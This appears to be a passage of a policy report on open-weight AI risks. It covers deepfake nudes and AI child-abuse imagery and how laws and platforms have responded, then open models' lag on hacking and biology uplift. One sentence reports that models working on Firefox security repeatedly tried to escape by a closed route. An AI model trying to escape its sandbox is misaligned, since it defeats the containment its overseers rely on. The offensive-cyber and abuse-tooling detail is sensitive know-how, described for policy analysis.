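In August 2022 Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, and people almost immediately used it to make sexual pictures of real women. Governments have had four years to respond. Their record is more direct evidence than the cases of encryption, songs and guns, because it concerns model weights that were public from the start.

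### From a downloaded model to an abusive picture

Stable Diffusion came with a filter that blanked out nude pictures, but anyone running the model could remove the filter by changing a few lines of code. In November 2022 Stability AI released a second version, trained on data with most of the nudity taken out. Many users complained and stayed with the old one. In August 2024 Runway, the company that had published the popular version 1.5, deleted it from Hugging Face. Other people uploaded copies, and *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that version 1.5 was still getting more than three million downloads a month there in early 2025.

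Users also adapted the model to particular people. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 modified models made to depict an identifiable person, nearly all of them on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The targets ranged from film stars to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and 96% of the targets in a sample of 2,000 were women. Making such a model took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a good home computer. The researchers judged the models by their names and labels, so they couldn't tell how many people used the models for abuse.

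Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues.

Most people who want a fake nude picture of someone they know probably upload a photograph to a "nudify" website or app, which sends back a version showing the person naked, and never handle a model file. These are hosted services, so the operator could refuse the request. But some seem to run on public weights. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that at least two leading sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen.

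Other cases don't involve open weights. In January 2026 users of the social network X were getting its hosted chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised pictures in 11 days. After regulators in several countries objected, X restricted the feature for all its users, which Stability AI could not do with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model.

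### What each law forbids

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish an intimate picture of someone without their consent. Free Speech Coalition's *Reminder*, a notice to the adult industry, says the ban covers both real pictures and "digital forgeries". Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such a picture, and any duplicates, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms that fail to do so risk a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

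IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains that the removal duty applies to services that "primarily" provide a forum for users' content. That describes a social network much better than a nudify site, which may give the picture to one customer and publish nothing. The Federal Trade Commission still sent warning letters about 12 nudify sites, alleging that they gave victims no way to request removal (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply*, 2026). A site could resolve that complaint by adding a removal request form while continuing to make the pictures.

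British law applies to earlier steps. In England and Wales, sharing a faked intimate picture of an adult without consent has been a crime since January 2024, and making one has been a crime since February 2026. The government also wants to outlaw image generators built to make child abuse material. *Harm without limits* (2026), from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, describes a new offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering one of these generators. The bill was close to becoming law in March 2026. Like the Australian law on gun blueprints, the offence would cover a file that nobody had used yet, but an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion would stay legal.

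The European Union's ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It forbids supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). It also covers child sexual abuse material. Providers must build in adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). A general image tool without them could therefore break the law even if nobody advertises it for undressing people.

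This requirement is less clear for developers who publish weights, since users can remove the safeguards. The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify sites for unfair competition, arguing that they were breaking existing state and federal laws on intimate images and child abuse material.

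Of these laws, only the British offences clearly cover someone who makes a picture of an adult colleague at home and shows it to nobody. The Take It Down Act requires publication, and the EU ban probably doesn't apply to private individuals, because the AI Act generally leaves out personal use.

### Civitai and the companies around it

Payment firms, rather than a court, prompted the most sweeping removal of models so far. Civitai lost its card processor in May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes how the site had already been adding notices to some "bounties", rewards that users offered for custom models, stating that only safe-for-work images of real people were allowed. That month, Civitai banned all models of real people, citing payment firms and new laws, according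 to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. A competitor, Tensor.Art, restricted similar content under the same pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Users had organised to save them before they were deleted. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that more than 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face under names like "Test model", so that a search for an actress's name wouldn't find them.

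At least a tenth of the deleted models were therefore public again, and nobody knows how many others were saved privately. The ban probably deterred newcomers, who now had to know where to look, but did little to stop people who already had the files. Nobody has measured how many images it prevented. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that Civitai turned to cryptocurrency payments.

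Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, got Hugging Face to change its terms. Users must now take steps to stop the models they upload from producing child exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face must enforce this rule when it learns of a breach or risk a fine of up to A$49.5 million, according to SBS's *Deepfake 'nudify' services used by thousands of Australians blocked by government*. The change doesn't deal with the disguised celebrity models, most of which depict adults.

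Advertising networks and technical suppliers have been less strict. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 25,000 advertisements for nudify tools on Meta's platforms in 2025. Six of ten leading sites let users log in with a Google account, and five used Cloudflare's internet services. In December 2026 Mantzarlis found that such sites still relied on both companies, and that Meta still ran an advertisement for the platform behind one of the sites. The European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep these tools from spreading, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

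Search engines make the sites easy to find. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an experiment by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who ran 6,000 Google searches for public figures' names plus the word "deepfake". A deepfake pornography site appeared on the first page of results in 99.69% of the searches.

Search results can also outlast the sites. In September 2026, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 sites for all 720 members of the European Parliament (*Targeted and Ignored*, 2026). For ten members, Google still listed pages from CFAKE, a site that authorities had seized in June. The pictures were gone, but the listings still linked the politicians' names to pornography. The researchers want search engines to drop every result from a domain as soon as authorities seize it.

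Some evidence suggests that a legal duty speeds up removal. The University of Michigan School of Information's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* describes an experiment run before the Take It Down Act's 48-hour rule applied. Researchers uploaded 50 AI-generated nude pictures to X, then reported half as copyright infringement and half under X's own rule against non-consensual nudity. American law gives platforms a strong reason to act on copyright reports. X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright within about a day, and none of the other 25 within three weeks. Repeating the experiment now would show whether the Act has closed the gap.

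### Have nudify services lost business?

By June 2025, ten of the sites in San Francisco's suit were offline or closed to Californians, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000 and stop. Pokharel reports in *US Seizes Two Deepfake Porn Sites in First Public Enforcement* that the US Justice Department has also seized two websites that published abusive images, in the first publicly known seizure under the Take It Down Act.

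Australia has acted against these services more systematically. In late 2025 eSafety acted against a British company that ran three of the country's most-visited nudify services. The company withdrew them, and they later returned under a new owner with age checks. Three more services withdrew in June 2026, after eSafety gave one company 14 days to start checking ages. The seven most-used services have now left or taken steps to comply, according to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia*. But the rules behind these actions are meant to keep children from using the services, so an adult who passes an age check can still upload a female colleague's photograph.

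The European ban had achieved very little by its first day, when nine of the ten most-visited sites were still open to users in Germany and Italy. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a person who doesn't exist. None rejected it on content grounds, and six produced a nude picture for free. The sites' main precaution was to make users tick a box saying they had consent. The one top-ten site that seemed to have gone was under Estonian law, NewsIreland.EU reports. One day is far too short to judge a ban, though the operators had known since July that it was coming.

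Traffic figures are hard to compare because each count covers a different list of sites and operators can move to new addresses. Chiu's office said the 16 sites it sued had more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, or about 33 million a month. Indicator counted just over 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025, and the ten most-visited sites had more than 38 million in October 2026. The apparent two-thirds fall after the lawsuit and the full recovery that followed may therefore not be real. Indicator's figures for 2025 are more consistent and show a 4% rise in six months, which suggests that the trade wasn't shrinking at the time.

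Regulators can shut down particular commercial services or push them out of a country, especially where the operator has a company they can sue. They haven't yet shown that this reduces the total number of customers.

### Where did the users go?

The best evidence on displacement concerns MrDeepfakes, a large site for sharing sexual deepfakes. A service provider cut it off, and it closed on 5 May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tracked three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. For each site, they combined several ordinary pornography sections into a mix that had closely followed the deepfake section before the vote, then used it to predict what would have happened to the deepfake section without the vote and the closure.

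On one large forum, the deepfake section received 737 more posts a week than predicted and 111 more newly active contributors. The request board on 4chan received about 3,300 more posts. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86% asked for sexual fakes, mostly of private people such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates. The third site gained about 100 AI-generated posts a week, but its sections for "fakes" and "celebrities" didn't change significantly.

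Former MrDeepfakes users can't account for all of this growth. MrDeepfakes collected about 48,700 posts in seven years, roughly 130 a week, which is much less than the increase on the first forum alone. Posting on that forum had also begun to pull ahead in March, before the vote. Better tools may explain part of the growth. Alibaba, for example, published the weights of its video model Wan 2.1 in late February 2025. Ordinary pornography sections are a poor control for the effect of better tools, because a new image or video model affects them much less.

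The study is therefore good evidence that the vote and the closure didn't suppress deepfake sharing on these sites, and weaker evidence that they increased it. It can't show the effect of the 48-hour removal duty, because the duty began more than seven months after the data ended.

People who post on such forums are also more committed than people who try a nudify app once. Nobody seems to have tracked individual users after a nudify site closed, so the study of the film-streaming site kino.to is still the best guide to casual users.

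Police can catch some casual users. In South Korea, where groups on the messaging app Telegram made thousands of fakes of students in 2024, more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers, according to the Internet Watch Foundation. The country then made it a crime to possess or view sexual deepfakes. A teenager is more likely than an anonymous forum member to have something to lose, but the arrests don't show how many other users stopped.

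### Offenders who run their own models

On dark-web forums, people who make child sexual abuse material advise one another to avoid cloud-based models because they worry that the companies keep records that could identify them. Some forums ban members who try these models. Monitoring by hosts seems to deter these offenders from using hosted models, but they run open models offline instead. In December 2025, Internet Watch Foundation analysts found 202 specialised models on a single forum, some of them trained on pictures of known victims.

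Police have mostly caught people who make abusive images with AI when they shared or sold them. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of abusive images. Instagram had reported his account, and prosecutors say he sent some of the images to a 15-year-old boy. In Britain, Hugh Nelson made images with commercial software, sold them and told an undercover officer about it. A judge jailed him for 18 years in October 2024. In February 2025, Europol announced 25 arrests linked to one seller of AI-generated material.

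People who make pictures alone and share nothing are much harder to find, and American law may not forbid what they do. The judge in Anderegg's case dismissed the charge of possessing obscene pictures at home because the Constitution protected that possession, but let the other charges continue. Closing nudify sites or cutting off Civitai's card payments would barely affect people like this. As with printed guns, laws against possession help only if police have another reason to search.

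### Why are the counts rising?

The numbers of closed sites, deleted models and arrests measure enforcement, and they can all go up while abuse gets worse. Visits and posts measure use, but few figures come from victims. The best available are from Report Remove, a British helpline where under-18s can report sexual pictures of themselves and, since 2025, say if they think a picture is fake.

| Count | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 | What it measures |
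|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated child abuse images | About 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 | What IWF analysts found and assessed |
| AI-generated child abuse videos | 13 | 3,443 | – | The same |
| Reports to the IWF containing such material | 193 | 491 | – | Finds and tip-offs, each covering one or many pictures |
| Report Remove cases with suspected fakes | – | 397 | 420 | Harm, as far as children report it |

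The figures for 2025 images and for Report Remove come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* and *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). The 2026 image count comes from *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026), and the number of reports comes from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The 2024 image figure is an estimate based on the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), which gives a total of 8,029 images and videos found in 2025, 14% more than the year before. Almost none of the 2024 total was video.

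Within that 14% rise, still images fell by about a third. The fall probably wasn't a success for the law, because analysts found more images in the next six months than in all of 2025, and offenders had meanwhile taken up video. The counts also depend on where analysts look, since one busy forum can change the total for a year. AI-generated images were only 1% of all the child abuse images the IWF acted on in 2025.

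Better detection explains some of the increase, but probably not all of it. Analysts would have noticed realistic AI videos in 2024 if there had been thousands on the sites they watch. New rules from Ofcom, the British regulator, will make more sites compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. The rules may raise future counts, but they came too late to affect these.

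The helpline's cases don't depend on how hard analysts search, and they came in about twice as fast in early 2026 as in 2025. Some of that increase may be because more children knew about the helpline or the new option. The IWF's own counts are certainly too low, because it can't see models and pictures that offenders keep offline or swap over encrypted networks. Abuse has most likely grown despite the new laws, though nobody can say by how much, and it might have grown faster without them.

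### Using the European ban as a test

Researchers can measure the effect of the EU ban better than that of earlier bans because they have a rough baseline for traffic. In October 2026 the ten leading sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU, out of 38 million worldwide. If EU visits halve while visits from elsewhere hold steady, the ban is probably responsible, unless Europeans are using VPNs to disguise their location.

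Fewer visits wouldn't prove that there were fewer victims, so someone also has to survey the people at risk. In one American survey that Hawkins and colleagues cite, 15% of high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. If European countries asked the same question every year, about 2,000 pupils a year would be enough to detect a fall from 15% to 12% if their answers were independent. Pupils at the same school hear about the same cases, so in practice the survey would need more. It should also ask whether anyone has made a sexual deepfake of the pupils themselves, and when.

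Investigators would also need to record how each picture was made. Some files contain data naming the model and software, although offenders can remove it. If site visits and the number of victims both fell, the ban would be stopping casual users. If visits fell but the number of victims didn't, and more of the pictures came from models on private computers, users would have switched to those models, and blocking more sites would do little to prevent further abuse.

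## Do defenders get enough time?

The European ban on nudify apps took effect more than four years after Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights. Hospitals and software companies will probably have much less time to prepare for open models that can hack. Toner calls this time the adaptation buffer, and it helps only if they can finish the necessary work before it ends. Researchers have measured most of the buffer for hacking by counting the months until an open model matches a closed one on the same tests.

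### How far behind are open models at hacking?

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first public comparison of open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest 18 suited a technical person who knew little about security. Another 25 suited someone with one to three years' experience, 19 suited someone with three to ten years', and the remaining eight usually took more than ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months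 older.

AISI also had the models attack simulated networks without human help. One of these, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. AISI put open models' overall lag behind closed ones at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

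The open models were also cheaper to run. A network attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open models through other providers. V4-Pro also made less progress for its lower price, because it got stuck earlier in the network. But on short tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost 28 cents a task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

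AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few test networks. The networks had no security staff responding to attacks and no penalty for setting off alarms. When a model stalled, the testers couldn't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. The testers also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The results can't be used to predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models whose hacking ability jumped sharply in April 2026.

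Kimi K3 was an early test of that. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK and US government testers gave it 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measured how far it got towards a working attack. The leading American models scored 76.2%, K3 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and K3 in none.

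K3 did better on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly found K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks, but K3 solved none of the tests in the hardest set.

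The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer couldn't have got the same results from them. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap between what a criminal can get from K3 and from a hosted American model is therefore smaller than the gap between their scores.

The Decoder suggests why K3 may be weak at hacking. The US science adviser has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on its answers would have seen few good examples. If that is right, a host's filters give defenders more time as well as stopping individual users. But a developer can train a model for hacking directly, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.

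By October, GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index. It scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the leading closed models scored 171 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Barry puts open models six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), though some of the scores rest on only a few tests. AISI compares release dates, and by that method GLM-5.3 was five or six months behind GPT-5.4.

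Open models lag less on general ability than on hacking. Epoch AI estimates that the general lag has averaged four months since January 2026. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. A government that judged the hacking risk from general benchmarks would therefore probably underestimate how much time it has.

Closed models have since moved ahead again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The network again had no defenders, and a setup error gave the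 model a head start. If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open model will do the same in the first half of 2027.

### Finding flaws before attackers do

Defenders who get a closed model first can use it to look for unknown flaws. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 found 22 in Firefox in two weeks, according to Anthropic, and Mozilla shipped the fixes in February. GLM-5.2, the first open model to match Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, came out in June.

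Mozilla then got early access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). More than 100 people contributed code. The logs also recorded repeated attempts by the models to escape by a route that Mozilla had closed in an earlier redesign, so some of the protection predated these models.

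Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April to give selected companies and open-source projects access to Mythos, and it had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Repairs have been much slower. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 37,966 findings but only 217 repairs. Nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 repairs had been added since September.

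Those numbers make the project look worse than it is. The ledger covers only open-source software, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, and omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make in their own products. It also goes months without an update, and Anthropic had made only 7,349 of the findings public. Even so, only 3% of those public findings were marked as fixed, down from about 7% in September, when Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) counted 202 repairs among 2,736 findings.

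A model can search thousands of programs at once, but volunteers still have to check its reports and write many of the repairs. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's data (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). The delay has done little visible damage so far, since VulnCheck knows of only two cases in which attackers used a flaw credited to Anthropic.

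Proving that code can't fail in a particular way can protect it for longer than searching it for bugs. Proofs used to take a lot of work. The one for seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years. In October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, after repairing bugs in some of them. A separate program checks every step of a proof. A better hacking model can't cause a failure that a correct proof rules out, but it can look for a kind of failure that the proof doesn't cover. One of the proofs, for example, covers only single-threaded test programs and inputs up to a set size.

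### When the repair reveals the flaw

A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program. Building an attack this way used to take skilled people days or weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017, for instance, came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott et al., 2026) reports that Mythos Preview built working attacks from eight of 18 Firefox patches, the first in under an hour, and from eight of 21 Windows patches, for about $2,000 each.

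Users don't get repairs that quickly. In Xiao and colleagues' sample, Firefox repairs were visible in the public source code for a median of 19 days before release. One of Microsoft's faster update services takes seven days to offer a repair to 90% of a company's devices, and doesn't force a restart until day 11. But an attacker still has to find targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection, and the test didn't include those steps.

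Lee reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open model, GLM-5.3, can now do this too. It turned unreleased Firefox repairs into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The buffer helps defenders only if they have spent the preceding months learning to install updates faster, because attackers see a newly published repair at the same moment they do. Mozilla has sped up its updates, moving its small releases from monthly to roughly weekly.

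Many organisations fall far short of that. At 1,293 firms, between 86% and 97% of the unrepaired critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old (Zorz, 2026, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*). These percentages leave out flaws that were already repaired, so they don't show how long firms usually take. A firm that repairs 95 flaws out of 100 within a week and forgets the other five will soon have a list made up almost entirely of old ones. But a few extra months won't help with flaws that nobody is working on.

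In September, *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) reported no increase in attacks on previously unknown flaws. Sanabria guessed that criminals were doing well enough with old ones. If so, open models may add to the risk mainly by replacing skilled labour. K3 succeeds in one in ten runs on The Last Ones. If each run cost $85, as with Opus, a success would cost about $850 and save an expert 20 hours. A real company with staff watching its network would be a harder target.

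On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. Word had leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget later described. Five days after the release, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation. Defenders had found the flaws first and seem to have avoided widespread attacks for at least those five days. They also had more help than they would with most flaws, because the whole industry was paying attention.

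In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who has long argued for open models, discusses that month's run of serious flaws and takes reports of overworked emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. Hugging Face's chief executive is also optimistic, and says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

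### From Mythos to Kimi K3: a timeline

AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. The weights of K3, apparently the first open model to complete it, were due to be published by 27 July. Defenders had 111 days between Glasswing's launch on 7 April and that date.

Suppose a defender used Mythos on the first day to find a flaw in a program that 10,000 organisations run. Anthropic explains that, by convention, the finder keeps a flaw secret for up to 90 days while the maintainers repair it. If the maintainers took all 90 days, they would release the repair on 6 July, and organisations would have 21 days to install it before the open model arrived. The table shows how many would still be exposed by then if half of those remaining installed the repair in every period shown.

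| Days to write the repair | Half of the rest install it every | Exposed if the lag is 111 days | Exposed if the lag is 210 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 7 days | 1 | 0 |
| 14 | 30 days | 1,060 | 110 |
| 14 | 90 days | 4,740 | 2,210 |
| 90 | 7 days | 1,250 | 0 |
| 90 | 30 days | 6,160 | 625 |
| 90 | 90 days | 8,510 | 3,970 |

If a repair takes 90 days and the number still exposed then halves every 30 days, the longer lag cuts that number by about nine-tenths. If the slowest organisations are typical, the longer lag cuts it by only about half, and nearly 4,000 are still exposed after seven months. The fastest organisations hardly need the extra time if the repair comes quickly.

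Writing the repair a day sooner helps defenders exactly as much as adding a day to the lag, and it doesn't restrict anyone's model. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, is pushing for faster repairs. It will publish details after 90 days whether or not a repair exists, and the limit will fall to 30 days in 2028 (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). In the table's middle case, a 30-day repair would reduce the number exposed after 111 days from 6,160 to about 1,540. But if the maintainers miss the deadline, attackers get the details before anyone has a repair.

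The calculation assumes the danger begins with K3's release, although K3 usually failed the test. Defenders would have more time if the danger began only once an open model succeeded as often as Mythos, and less if attackers found the flaw on their own.

Better data could replace most of these assumptions. The most useful would be installation dates for the same repairs at hospitals, schools, banks and power companies. If the number of unrepaired hospitals halved every 30 days, a seven-month lag would protect about 94% of them, even if the repair took 90 days. If it halved every 90 days, about 40% would still be exposed, and paying for shared security staff would probably help more than another month's delay. Anthropic's partners could publish how many flaws they have repaired in their own products. AISI could measure the lag to a fixed success rate, such as five runs in ten, on a network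 with defenders present. Investigators could record how soon attacks follow each published repair and whether they involved an open model.

### Biology needs years, not months

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) say in *The Next Mythos Moments* that a few weeks' warning may have been enough for the companies that repaired important software before Mythos became widely available. Vaccines, stockpiles and more resilient infrastructure take far longer. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for Covid-19 vaccines. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, American regulators authorised the first vaccine that December, and vaccinating most adults took until well into 2021.

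Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would be late. If nothing slowed the outbreak and cases doubled every four days, one case would become about 33 million in that time. A six-month lag between closed and open models matters little on this timescale unless masks, DNA screening and disease monitoring are already in place.

Amodei also fears that capable models could make the attack itself quick. Some of the best evidence is in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for a procedure with viruses. The odds of writing workable instructions were 4.7 times as high for people with a leading model as for people with only the internet. If a fifth of the internet group had succeeded, for example, just over half of the model group would have. Models were also up to 90% better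 than human experts at advising on experiments that had gone wrong, but they still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

Open models were already close behind in August 2025, when OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on practical laboratory knowledge before releasing its weights. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model and that the top models were within five points of human experts. Defenders therefore no longer have a buffer before open models can give that level of advice.

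Sceptics reply that good advice isn't enough to make a weapon. Zhang lists six attributes of an attacker: technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model can supply knowledge and some skill, but not a laboratory or months of undisturbed work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but the anthrax it sprayed over Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless strain and killed nobody.

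*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory on a series of tasks that together resembled part of a virologist's work. Only 5.2% of those with AI models completed the main sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. These percentages represent about four and five people, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the models. The group with models also did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

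How much AI increases an attacker's chance of success depends on whether it helps with the laboratory work as well as the instructions. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting the instructions right, a 20% chance of obtaining the materials and a 5% chance of doing the laboratory work. The overall chance of success is 0.5%. Perfect instructions would double it to 1%. If the model's advice also raised the chance of success in the laboratory to 20%, the overall chance would be 4%, eight times the original.

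Amodei's claim about how long defence takes is therefore well supported, but no public evidence yet shows that a model lets a novice build such a weapon quickly. That uncertainty is a poor reason to wait, because defences such as DNA screening also take time to set up.

Researchers could repeat the laboratory trial every year, using harmless materials and the latest open models with their safeguards removed. They would need about 430 people in each group for a good chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. They should include people with some biology training, who may gain more from a model than novices do. Health agencies could meanwhile run drills to measure how long it takes to get masks to every hospital worker and to produce the first million doses of a new vaccine. If trained people with models began to succeed far more often while those drills still took months, Amodei's fear would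 be well founded, and governments would have a strong reason to stop the next such model from being published. If several generations of models made no difference in the laboratory, governments would have more time to build the defences.
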